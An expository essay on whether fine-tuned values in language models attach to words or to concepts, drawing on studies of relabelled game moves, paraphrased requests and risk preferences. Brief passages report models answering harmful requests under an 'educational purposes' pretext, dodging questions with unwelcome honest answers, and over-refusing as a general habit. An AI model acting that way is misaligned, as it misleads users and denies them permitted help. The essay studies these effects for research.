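# Do fine-tuned values attach to words or to concepts?

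## What it means for a trained value to attach to a word or to a concept

Developers fine-tune a general-purpose language model to turn it into an assistant that is honest, cautious or fair, either by showing it examples of good responses or by scoring the responses it writes. But any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with fraud may be responding to the fraud itself, or to the words used in the fraudulent requests it was trained on. Models that follow these two rules behave alike on familiar requests and differ on unfamiliar ones, so good behaviour during training does not show how broadly the model will apply the value.

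### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens, $u_1$ to $u_n$:

$$P_\theta(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(u_i \mid u_{<i})$$

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's numerical parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $-\sum_i \log P_\theta(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th token and $u_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

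A pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with more questions, about Germany and then Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with responses they approve of and train the model to imitate the responses. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the response $y$ and skips those of the prompt $x$:

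$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

No term in this formula stands for a value. If the training responses refuse requests for help with swindles, lowering the loss makes those refusals more probable, token by token, after those requests. Different internal changes that produce the same probabilities give the same loss.

Preference training works from comparisons. People, or other models acting as judges, see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers then usually fit a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single score $r$. The standard version assumes that the chance of a judge preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores, and it minimises

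$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of two points corresponds to a preference in 88% of comparisons.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

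$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

in which $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a copy from before RL began. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart in the responses they give, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that adjusts the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model at all.

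These methods leave different ambiguities about what the model learns. An SFT example specifies every token of the response, so a model can learn to imitate its style as well as its decision. A reward is one number for a whole response and doesn't show which property led to it. The reward model may have learned to favor an incidental feature of the comparisons, which RL then amplifies. The RLHF Book lists a bias towards longer answers among the known problems.

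Each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector called its activation. To find the direction for a trait, researchers average the activations from responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that suppress it, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Researchers can use it to change what the model represents without changing the words of the prompt.

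### What counts as a trained value

Researchers can study a model's choices without settling whether it "really" values anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks, and each model had to name its choice and then start on the work. Earlier studies had mostly asked models what they would prefer, without requiring them to act on their answers.

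A trained value is a stable tendency, produced by fine-tuning, to choose or favour one kind of action or outcome over another. To show that a value is trained, researchers must compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had no access to the pretrained versions of their models, so they could not tell which of the preferences they found came from pretraining.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) make the definition computable by treating a value as a function that takes a scenario and two possible actions and returns one of the actions. They test it in scenarios where two values recommend different actions, because a value that never conflicts with another is hard to distinguish from a habit. They trained copies of four base models, each copy on a single value from Anthropic's published constitution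 for its Claude models, using SFT for some and DPO for others. They then measured how each copy's choices shifted on the other values.

Training a model on one value also shifted others, and the values' names were a poor guide to which ones. Similarity between two values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one shifted the other. For similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values, the correlation was about 0.45. That still leaves most of the pattern unexplained, and it does not by itself show whether values attach to words or to concepts. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model trained on data labelled "honesty" has learned what a reader would understand by that label.

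A model can choose consistently because of something unrelated to meaning, such as the order of the options. Wang and colleagues shuffled which task came first in each pair and found that some models strongly favoured one position. On their set of everyday questions, six of the 20 models picked their favoured position about three times in four when the options were otherwise equal. The researchers could correct for this because they knew to look for it. They also warn that the features they labelled may only accompany whatever drives the choices. Finding out which feature drives them requires changing the features one at a time.

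### Attachment, defined by changing one thing at a time

A trained value attaches to a feature when changing that feature alone changes the behaviour. Two kinds of feature matter most here. A surface feature is a property of the text itself, such as a word, a phrasing, a language or a format, that can change while the meaning stays the same. A concept is what differently worded texts with the same meaning have in common. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a model takes action $a$ in response to request $x$. Let $x_w$ be a rewording of $x$ that keeps its meaning, and $x_m$ a version that keeps nearly all the words and changes the meaning in a way that bears on the value. Then

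$$S = \big|\,p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x_w)\,\big| \qquad\qquad C = \big|\,p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x_m)\,\big|$$

with both quantities averaged over many requests and many edits. The absolute values keep opposite effects from cancelling: a rewording that raises refusals by 0.3 and another that lowers them by 0.3 show strong dependence on wording, yet their signed average is zero.

The two measurements have precedents in tests of ordinary language software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) distinguish invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, from directional tests, where the output should change in a known way. Google's commercial system for rating the mood of a text failed on $S$. When they swapped one place name for another in messages to airlines, its rating changed in 20.8% of cases. BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to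 spot duplicate questions, failed on $C$. It scored 91.1% on the standard benchmark, but it got 98% of pairs wrong when the questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm.

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse to help deceive a customer. The original request is "Write to the customer that this refurbished phone is new." A rewording is "Draft a note that leaves the buyer believing this reconditioned handset has never had an owner." A third request, "Write to the customer that this refurbished phone is not new", uses almost the same words as the original but has a different meaning, and the model should help with it because it is honest. The table gives invented refusal rates for four possible results of the training.

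| What the model has learned | Original request | Rewording | Honest near-twin | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse deception | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Refuse a familiar phrasing | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Refuse everything | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Something mixed | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

All four refuse the original request equally often, so a test made of requests like those in training would give them the same score. Low $S$ with high $C$ indicates that the value is attached to the concept, and the reverse indicates that it is attached to the wording.

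The model that refuses everything has the lowest $S$ in the table, so a test that used only paraphrases would rank it first. A model that never refused would do just as well, because its behaviour would not vary with the wording either. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that, on its own benchmark, a model that gave the same generic answer to every dilemma would score as perfectly invariant despite having no moral sensitivity. A low $S$ is therefore informative only when $C$ is high.

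The mixed case is harder to interpret. The model may recognise deception, but only in the vocabulary used in its training. It may equally follow a purely verbal rule, such as refusing whenever "is new" appears, in which case its high $C$ comes from the inserted "not" and has nothing to do with honesty. No single near-twin can rule this out, because changing a text's meaning always changes some of its words. Another edit can help, such as "Write to the customer that this unopened phone is new", which keeps "is new" but makes the statement true. A model that tracks deception should agree to write it.

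*LexFlip* (2026), which tests whether automatic measures notice changes in legal meaning, makes only the first half of the comparison. It replaces the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") and checks whether the measure reacts. The paper acknowledges that such an edit isolates meaning only when compared with a paraphrase that preserves it, a control it did not include. It also notes that some of the tested systems trained on material close to negations and swaps of "must" for "may", so a good score may reflect familiarity with that type of edit. The same may be true of any estimate of $C$ that relies on inserting "not". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses a strict scoring rule, under which a model gets credit for a cluster of closely related inputs only if it is right on every one.

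Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions on different runs, and $S$ needs a baseline from repeating the same prompt. $a$ also needs to be an action rather than a text. In the moral-sensitivity study, irrelevant changes to a prompt often altered the answer's format or how finely it divided the considerations, while the moral content stayed much the same, so comparing the wording of answers would have overstated $S$.

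*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested how three leading models' decisions about clinical cases changed when the cases were repeated, reworded or ethically reversed. On identical repeats, 3% of decisions departed from a model's usual choice. Across five degrees of rewording, the average stayed below 9%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the repeats. Decisions flipped far more often when the researchers reversed the ethical direction of the case. For these models and cases, $S$ was therefore small and $C$ was not. The test did not compare these finished models with their pretrained versions, so it does not show how much of this pattern came from fine-tuning.

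### Why the examples do not settle it

The rows of the table match on the training request and differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure cannot select among them by the properties its designers care about, so incidental details such as the random starting point determine which one it returns.

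Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts let us estimate only that difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, with invented numbers, a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with infections lasting ten days and $\beta = 0.7$ with infections lasting two. In the standard model, the first pair of values leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. Data from later in the epidemic would distinguish the two, but more early data would not. For a trained value, the equivalent of later data is an example in which the word and the concept point to different actions.

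D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the surface feature predicts better in the training data. Image classifiers for skin cancer, for example, relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already suspected. Something similar can happen with a value. Suppose nearly all the refusals in a dataset follow requests containing the word "scam", and careless annotators approved helpful answers to the few deceptive requests that lacked it. The rule about the word then fits the data better than the rule about deception, so training that works perfectly will favour it. A tie between two rules is a different problem. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) created such ties on purpose in *Deep Value Benchmark*, using examples in which a value and a shallow feature predict the choices equally well.

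How a tie is broken depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of some 5,000 cities. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Each model then learned to compute the angle between two lines that join four cities, from examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The median model reached an accuracy of 0.89 on new examples of that sort. On out-of-distribution questions, which mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of one another and did not predict which models would do well.

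The cause lay in the activations. When Yang and Park moved the internal representations of two poor models closer to those of a good one, mixed-region accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to match the good one's outputs left it at 0.07. So two models can give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning, learn the same examples about equally well, and still generalize differently, because only one of them already represents the cities on a common map. Angles between cities are very different from a value such as honesty, and these networks were tiny, but a related experiment on two larger language models also improved out-of-distribution accuracy by copying representations. If values behave in the same way, a model can attach a value to a concept only as well as it learned to represent that concept in pretraining.

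Training need not settle on a single rule either. When a word and a concept always occur together, both predict the right response, and the model can come to depend on both. A small formula makes this concrete. Let $W = 1$ when a request uses the familiar wording and $M = 1$ when it asks for deception, and suppose that

$$\log \frac{p(\text{refuse})}{1 - p(\text{refuse})} = b + 2W + 4M$$

so that the concept carries twice the weight of the wording. With $b = -3$, the model refuses a deceptive request in familiar words 95% of the time and in new words 73% of the time, which makes $S = 0.22$. Taking away the deception and keeping the familiar words brings refusals down to 27%, so $C = 0.68$. This value attaches to two features at once, and asking which of them it "really" attaches to has no answer beyond the weights.

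The same formula shows how misleading a measurement can be. Suppose pressure from a manager lowers $b$ to $-5$. The model then refuses 73% of deceptive requests in familiar words and 27% in new ones, so $S$ doubles to 0.46 although the weights have not changed. A very cautious model, with $b = 1$, refuses more than 99% of deceptive requests in either wording, and $S$ falls below 0.01 and $C$ to about 0.05. These figures resemble those of the model that refuses everything, although deception still counts for twice as much as wording. Tests are most informative when the model is close to undecided, which is another reason to use scenarios like those of Liu and colleagues, where honouring one value means giving up another.

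### Knowledge, ability and the habit of refusing

A model can label examples of a concept correctly without having any value that attaches to the concept. It may correctly label the lie about the refurbished phone as deceptive and the honest version as not deceptive almost every time, yet may write both when asked. In the terms used above, $C$ is high when the action is labelling the message and near zero when the action is refusing to write it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a general gap of this kind, with only weak agreement between the values models declared and those they acted on when making decisions in context.

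The format of a test can hide the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier measurements for relying on multiple-choice questions and on prompts that already mentioned the value, neither of which resembles an open conversation. A prompt that names honesty reveals to the model what is being tested. Evidence about a trained value should come from requests that don't mention the value and from actions the model carries out, as Wang and colleagues required.

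Lack of ability can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the deception sits in one clause of a forty-page contract and the model overlooks it. The model will help with the contract, $C$ will be low, and the result will look like a value that has failed to attach to the concept. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, systems from Microsoft and Amazon misjudged every sentence in a set like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the negation comes at the end. A system that cannot detect the negation cannot make its behaviour depend on it. Current models handle these sentences easily, but every model has some limit of this sort, so a test of attachment should first check that the model can tell the two versions apart when asked.

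Refusal causes the most trouble in practice because so many trained values lead to refusals. A model that declines to deceive customers, write malware or give dosages for dangerous drugs may have three values, or it may have one general tendency to refuse. Training that strengthens this tendency will raise the model's score on every value whose approved response is a refusal, so the model will seem to have learned several values at once. A request that closely resembles a deceptive one but is honest exposes the problem, because a model that tends to refuse in general will refuse it too.

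Bias tests can also miss refusals, because they often score the content of answers and a refusal has no content to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows that a model can therefore refuse questions about one nationality more often than questions about another without changing its bias score. Some of the small models tested did not show this disparity, so the study gives no estimate of how common it is. Its main contrast also involved North Korea, and the authors note that those refusals may have come from caution about sanctions rather than bias against a nationality. Both explanations are about concepts, and we cannot tell from the refusals alone which is correct.

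A model can avoid a question without refusing to answer it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that could choose which of two questions to answer tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. Other things being equal, they chose the other question about six times in seven. A test that looked only at the answers might find no dishonesty.

One remedy is to pick tasks where honouring the value requires something other than refusing. For example, a seller can ask for a listing for the refurbished phone and supply its history without saying what to include. The experimenter then checks whether the listing mentions that the phone is refurbished. A model gains nothing on this measure by refusing often, and the experimenter can still reword the request or change the phone's history and compute $S$ and $C$ as before.

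## Renaming the symbols of a task after training

In a relabelling test, researchers rename the symbols of a task, state the new names in the prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour follows them. They have run it mainly on games, where a program can check every answer. Games are very different from values such as honesty, but they let researchers distinguish between a model that has lost an ability and one that still has it but has tied it to the old words. That distinction is hard to make with honesty.

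### Two games and a change of rule

In General Points, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers, using each once, into a formula that equals 24. The prompt assigns numbers to the jack, queen and king. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with all three counting as 10, then tested it with them counting as 11, 12 and 13. A king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule, so the model then needs a different formula, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

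Their second task was finding a route through city streets. The moves were compass directions such as "north" in the training prompts and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test prompts. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. The researchers first gave the model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, enough SFT for it to answer in the required form. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows success under the new rule, counted per step for navigation.

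| Task under the new rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The paper's title sums up its interpretation of these figures, but the losses from SFT are more striking than the gains from RL. Before the extra training, the model already chose the right relative direction four times in five. SFT on compass directions almost destroyed that ability, while RL improved it slightly. Part of RL's improvement depended on feedback, since the model could revise its answer after reading the checker's reply. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved performance on General Points under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points, compared with only 0.48 with one round. RL also couldn't repair a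 model that had already had too much SFT, and that model kept applying the training rule.

Both rule changes do more than rename symbols. New card values require different arithmetic, and "left" depends on which way the traveller is facing. A model could therefore score low because it still relies on the old names or because the task is harder.

### Scoring the old names

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, removed this ambiguity with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions, each paired with the correct move found by a search program. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, they renamed the moves in the prompt, using the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or an arbitrary set in which an asterisk meant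 up and M meant right. The boards were no harder than in training.

Qwen solved 98% of puzzles under the original names and none under any of the new ones. Llama went from 92% to none.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment. The prompt lists the numbers 1 to 4 as the moves, but the game accepts only the four English words used in training. A model can succeed only if it still plays well and still answers with those words despite the prompt. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, which shows that the models had kept the skill but that training had attached it to the four words.

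Early in training, most of the models' answers had used the names that the prompt allowed, but this share then fell quickly. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed part of the training prompt. The board changed between examples but the lines defining the moves stayed the same, so a model could lower its loss without using those lines.

On General Points, Llama and Qwen were trained on the same examples with the same method but failed differently. With face cards worth 5, Llama's success rate fell from 0.71 to 0, but it was 0.68 when the checker secretly used the old value of 10. Llama's training had attached to the old value, which matches the Sokoban result. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.23 and was only 0.01 when the checker secretly used the old value, so its errors did not come from using that value.

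### Random names and written-out reasoning

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves during training. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words, substituted them for the moves, and stated in the prompt what each word meant. No single word then predicted the right answer, which removed the shortcut. They also tried chain-of-thought training, in which the example responses contain reasoning before the answer, and ran RL for comparison. The table gives the share of Sokoban puzzles solved.

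| Model and training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary marks | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, answers with random names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, chain of thought with random names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |
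| Llama, answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, answers with random names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Llama, chain of thought | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama, chain of thought with random names | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |

Training with random names restored nearly all the lost performance but slightly reduced performance under the original names. Training on chains of thought alone weakened the attachment to the original names without removing it. Llama trained this way still solved a third of the puzzles in the fake environment, which it could do only by answering in words that the prompt had replaced.

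Random names did not make the models better players. On larger boards with two boxes, random names lowered Qwen's success rate with answers only from 0.19 to 0.09. Chains of thought with random names raised it to 0.40. General Points shows the same limit. When Lin and colleagues varied the card values in training, Qwen's success rate with face cards worth 5 rose from 0.23 to 0.71. With face cards worth 12, a number it had never had to calculate with, its success rate rose only from 0.07 to 0.09. In both tests Qwen is told a new value for a familiar card, but it fails at 12 mostly because it gets the arithmetic wrong.

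### Whether supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with the right data matches or surpasses RL, but their Sokoban RL runs are a weak baseline for that claim. After RL, Llama solved only 43% of puzzles under the original names, so beating it under new names proves little. The reward also went to moves that matched the search program's choice, which makes this RL closer to imitation than rewarding solved puzzles would have been.

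A fairer measure of attachment is the share of its original success that a model keeps after the renaming. Depending on the new names, Llama kept 23% to 65% after RL and 21% to 43% after SFT on chains of thought with fixed names. Qwen kept 61% to 84% after RL and 22% to 80% after SFT. So with fixed names in training, RL held up about as well as SFT or better. SFT had a large advantage only when the training names were random, and Lin and colleagues report no RL run with random names.

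Lin and colleagues took the chains of thought from another model, Qwen3-8B, after training it by RL on the same games. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and discarded the wrong ones. SFT on these examples shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it doesn't show that developers could have skipped RL. For renaming itself, however, SFT is enough, because the answers-only examples came from a search program, without any RL, and random names still raised success from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92.

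Later work on the wider dispute points in the same direction. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues point out that RL typically learns from eight sampled responses per problem, while SFT gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one response per problem scored lower than RL, but it matched RL when given as many responses as RL had used, about 138,000, including wrong ones. SFT on the best mixture of responses beat RL, and 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL.

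The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one pass through 20,480 worked mathematics solutions did little to improve Qwen3-14B at science and coding and made it worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. They note that Chu and colleagues had trained without long written reasoning. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), likewise attributes much of SFT's poor record to unfavourable training conditions.

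Ren and colleagues also found a side effect that matters more for values than the gains do. Training on mathematics improved the models' reasoning across subjects, but the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests, and they justified doing so with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

One piece of evidence still favours RL. Models trained by SFT on examples of self-correction readily write "Let me recheck" but seldom fix their mistakes. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which such models corrected only 3% to 5% of their wrong answers, regardless of how many corrections the training data contained. They argue that RL avoids this problem because its reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so it strengthens the decision to revise as well as the words around it.

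### What the two methods change inside a model

RL may preserve the ability to follow new names because it changes the model less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for such a difference in the activations. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one vector for rebuilding the original model's activations, $w_O$, and another for the fine-tuned model's, $w_T$. The ratio

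$$\frac{\lVert w_T \rVert_1}{\lVert w_O \rVert_1 + \lVert w_T \rVert_1}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use, near 1 for one found only after fine-tuning, and near 0 for one that fine-tuning has removed.

Most features stayed near 0.5 under both methods. SFT produced many above 0.8 and removed others, and its most distinctive features appeared early and persisted. RL produced few extreme features, and its most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training. The pattern recurred in three models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT on mathematics, but only to 76.1% after RL.

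Shi and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method alone, arguing that both versions learned from the same data, but only the problems were the same. SFT used solutions written by a larger model, while RL used the model's own attempts. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT. Either difference could produce more new features by itself.

They also tried to show that particular features cause generalization. They took questions outside mathematics that the original model got wrong and the RL version got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL version across all the tasks. They found 50 in one model and 16 in another. Switching these off made the RL versions fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and forcing them on made the original models succeed on 12.5% to 56%. But on these questions the RL version starts at 100% and the original at zero,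 so any change in their scores had to be in the direction reported. On a question with four options, a model that abandons its wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. The causal claim is weak because there is no control that applies the same intervention to randomly chosen features.

Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether small changes help, by penalising SFT for moving away from the original model. A strong penalty on changes in output raised Llama's success with arbitrary marks in Sokoban from 0 to 0.77, but lowered its success under the original names from 0.92 to 0.78. The same penalty did not help Qwen. A strong penalty on changes in the parameters helped both models somewhat, but also reduced success under the original names. Staying close to the original model seems to protect some of its ability to read instructions, but less reliably than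 training with varied names does.

### From moves in a game to values

In both games the prompt defines each symbol, and the model should follow those definitions. Requests that involve a value rarely define their terms. A seller who writes "reconditioned handset" does not add that this means a refurbished phone, so the model has to know that from pretraining. A model could pass every relabelling test and still fail to recognise deception when it is phrased in unfamiliar words.

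Sticking to the vocabulary used in training is always a mistake in Sokoban, but a model with a sound value should sometimes ignore a new definition. If a prompt says that "option K" means telling the customer the truth, an honest model should choose option K. But if a user writes that "honest" will mean "reassuring" for the rest of the conversation, the same model should keep telling the truth.

The explanation for the failure does carry over to values. If every example in a safety dataset opens with the same written policy, a model can learn the approved responses without using the policy text, and it may keep applying the old policy after developers edit that text. It is unclear whether RL would avoid this problem. In the games, a program recognised correct answers exactly, but RL on values often relies on a reward model, which may itself be tied to particular words.

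### Preferences under new names

Few studies have relabelled a trained preference. The closest is *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, who trained models to be moderately cautious with resources. Under the target preference, $x$ dollars have utility $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, which makes a coin flip for $100 worth about $38. A model with this preference takes a sure $40 over the coin flip, but gives up a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

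Some versions were trained on the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions, through SFT on 1,000 worked answers or DPO on 600 pairs. Others were trained on a description of a character ("I am risk-averse") applied to open-ended situations, with no multiple-choice questions. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the questions by replacing dollars with hours of computing time or lives saved, replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", and removing the list of options.

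When the list was removed, the models trained on the benchmark often still answered in their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble. This is the closest parallel to a Sokoban model answering "up" after the prompt has renamed the move. Across four altered formats, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the benchmark. On two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better, so the advantage may be specific to Qwen. The comparison also uses the best of twelve character-trained versions.

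Replacing dollars with lives, however, changes the good at stake as well as the word, so a model could reasonably take different risks with lives. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) has the same problem. It used DPO to make models more or less willing to gamble and then gave them a questionnaire. The models' answers differed most on financial risks and less on health, ethical, recreational and social ones. The preference may have attached to financial vocabulary or to money itself.

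Option labels allow a cleaner test. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investments labelled A and B. Whether a model treats the same investment alike under two labels was among the checks that models did worst on. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one model to preset levels of caution, and its choices closely matched the targets. Matching a target on one kind of option set does not show that the preference would persist under new labels.

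Invented names would avoid the meanings that real names already have. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that people prefer one of two fictional currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, to see whether the models would adopt the preference. But that preference came from the prompt, not from training.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, worked in the opposite direction and taught a model new words from preference data. They added a word $w$ to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and trained only the vector $E_w$ that represents it:

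$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Every prompt $x$ contains the new word, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares chosen and rejected responses as DPO does. All other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

One new word stood for responses that Gemma rated highly. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" this word, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. Refusals were often the responses it rated lowest. No training example contained the negated phrase. The difference in average ratings was modest, at 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not". The experiment was designed so that the behaviour depends entirely on the word, yet the word combines with "not" roughly as an ordinary adjective would. So a trained preference can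 be triggered by a word alone and still draw on a concept that the model already had. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), compared how well such words and synonyms that the model proposed could steer its responses.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains a preference under fixed labels and then redefines the labels. Such a test could train a model, acting as a buyer, to choose whichever of two suppliers discloses defects. Every training prompt would state that "dax" suppliers disclose defects and "wug" suppliers hide them, and the prompts after training would state the reverse. A model that follows the definition would then choose the disclosing supplier nearly always, a model that follows the label almost never, and a model that uses neither about half the time.

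Swapping the existing labels works better here than inventing new ones. A buyer offered only "fep" and "zot" cannot choose "dax", so an attachment to the old label would look like guessing. The Sokoban test didn't have this problem because the model could write "up" even when the prompt didn't allow it, which is how the fake environment revealed its attachment to the old label.

The experimenter would also test the model before training and, to rule out misreading, ask the trained model which supplier discloses defects. The labels would stay fixed in one set of runs and be redrawn for every example in another. Both sets would include SFT, DPO and RL, each with the same number of responses, which would correct the uneven comparison by Lin and colleagues. In a final condition, the labels would keep their meanings, but the experimenter would state in the prompt that "honest" now means "discreet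 about defects". Ideally, this would not change the buyer's choices.

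## Rewording the question, and rewording what the reward model scores

Rewording is easier for a model to handle than renaming because the prompt introduces no new definitions. A paraphrase test checks whether the model behaves the same way when a familiar situation is described in different words. For models trained by RL, researchers can run the same test on the reward model. If its scores change with the wording, RL can pass that dependence on to the policy, the model being trained.

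### Clinical decisions under rewording

The clinical study described earlier, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, is a good model for such a test because it measured both $S$ and $C$ on the same cases. Each of its 50 cases describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to separate the neutral part of each description from the phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's wish for one treatment over another. They then reworded those phrases, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and wrote other versions that reversed the phrases' ethical direction.

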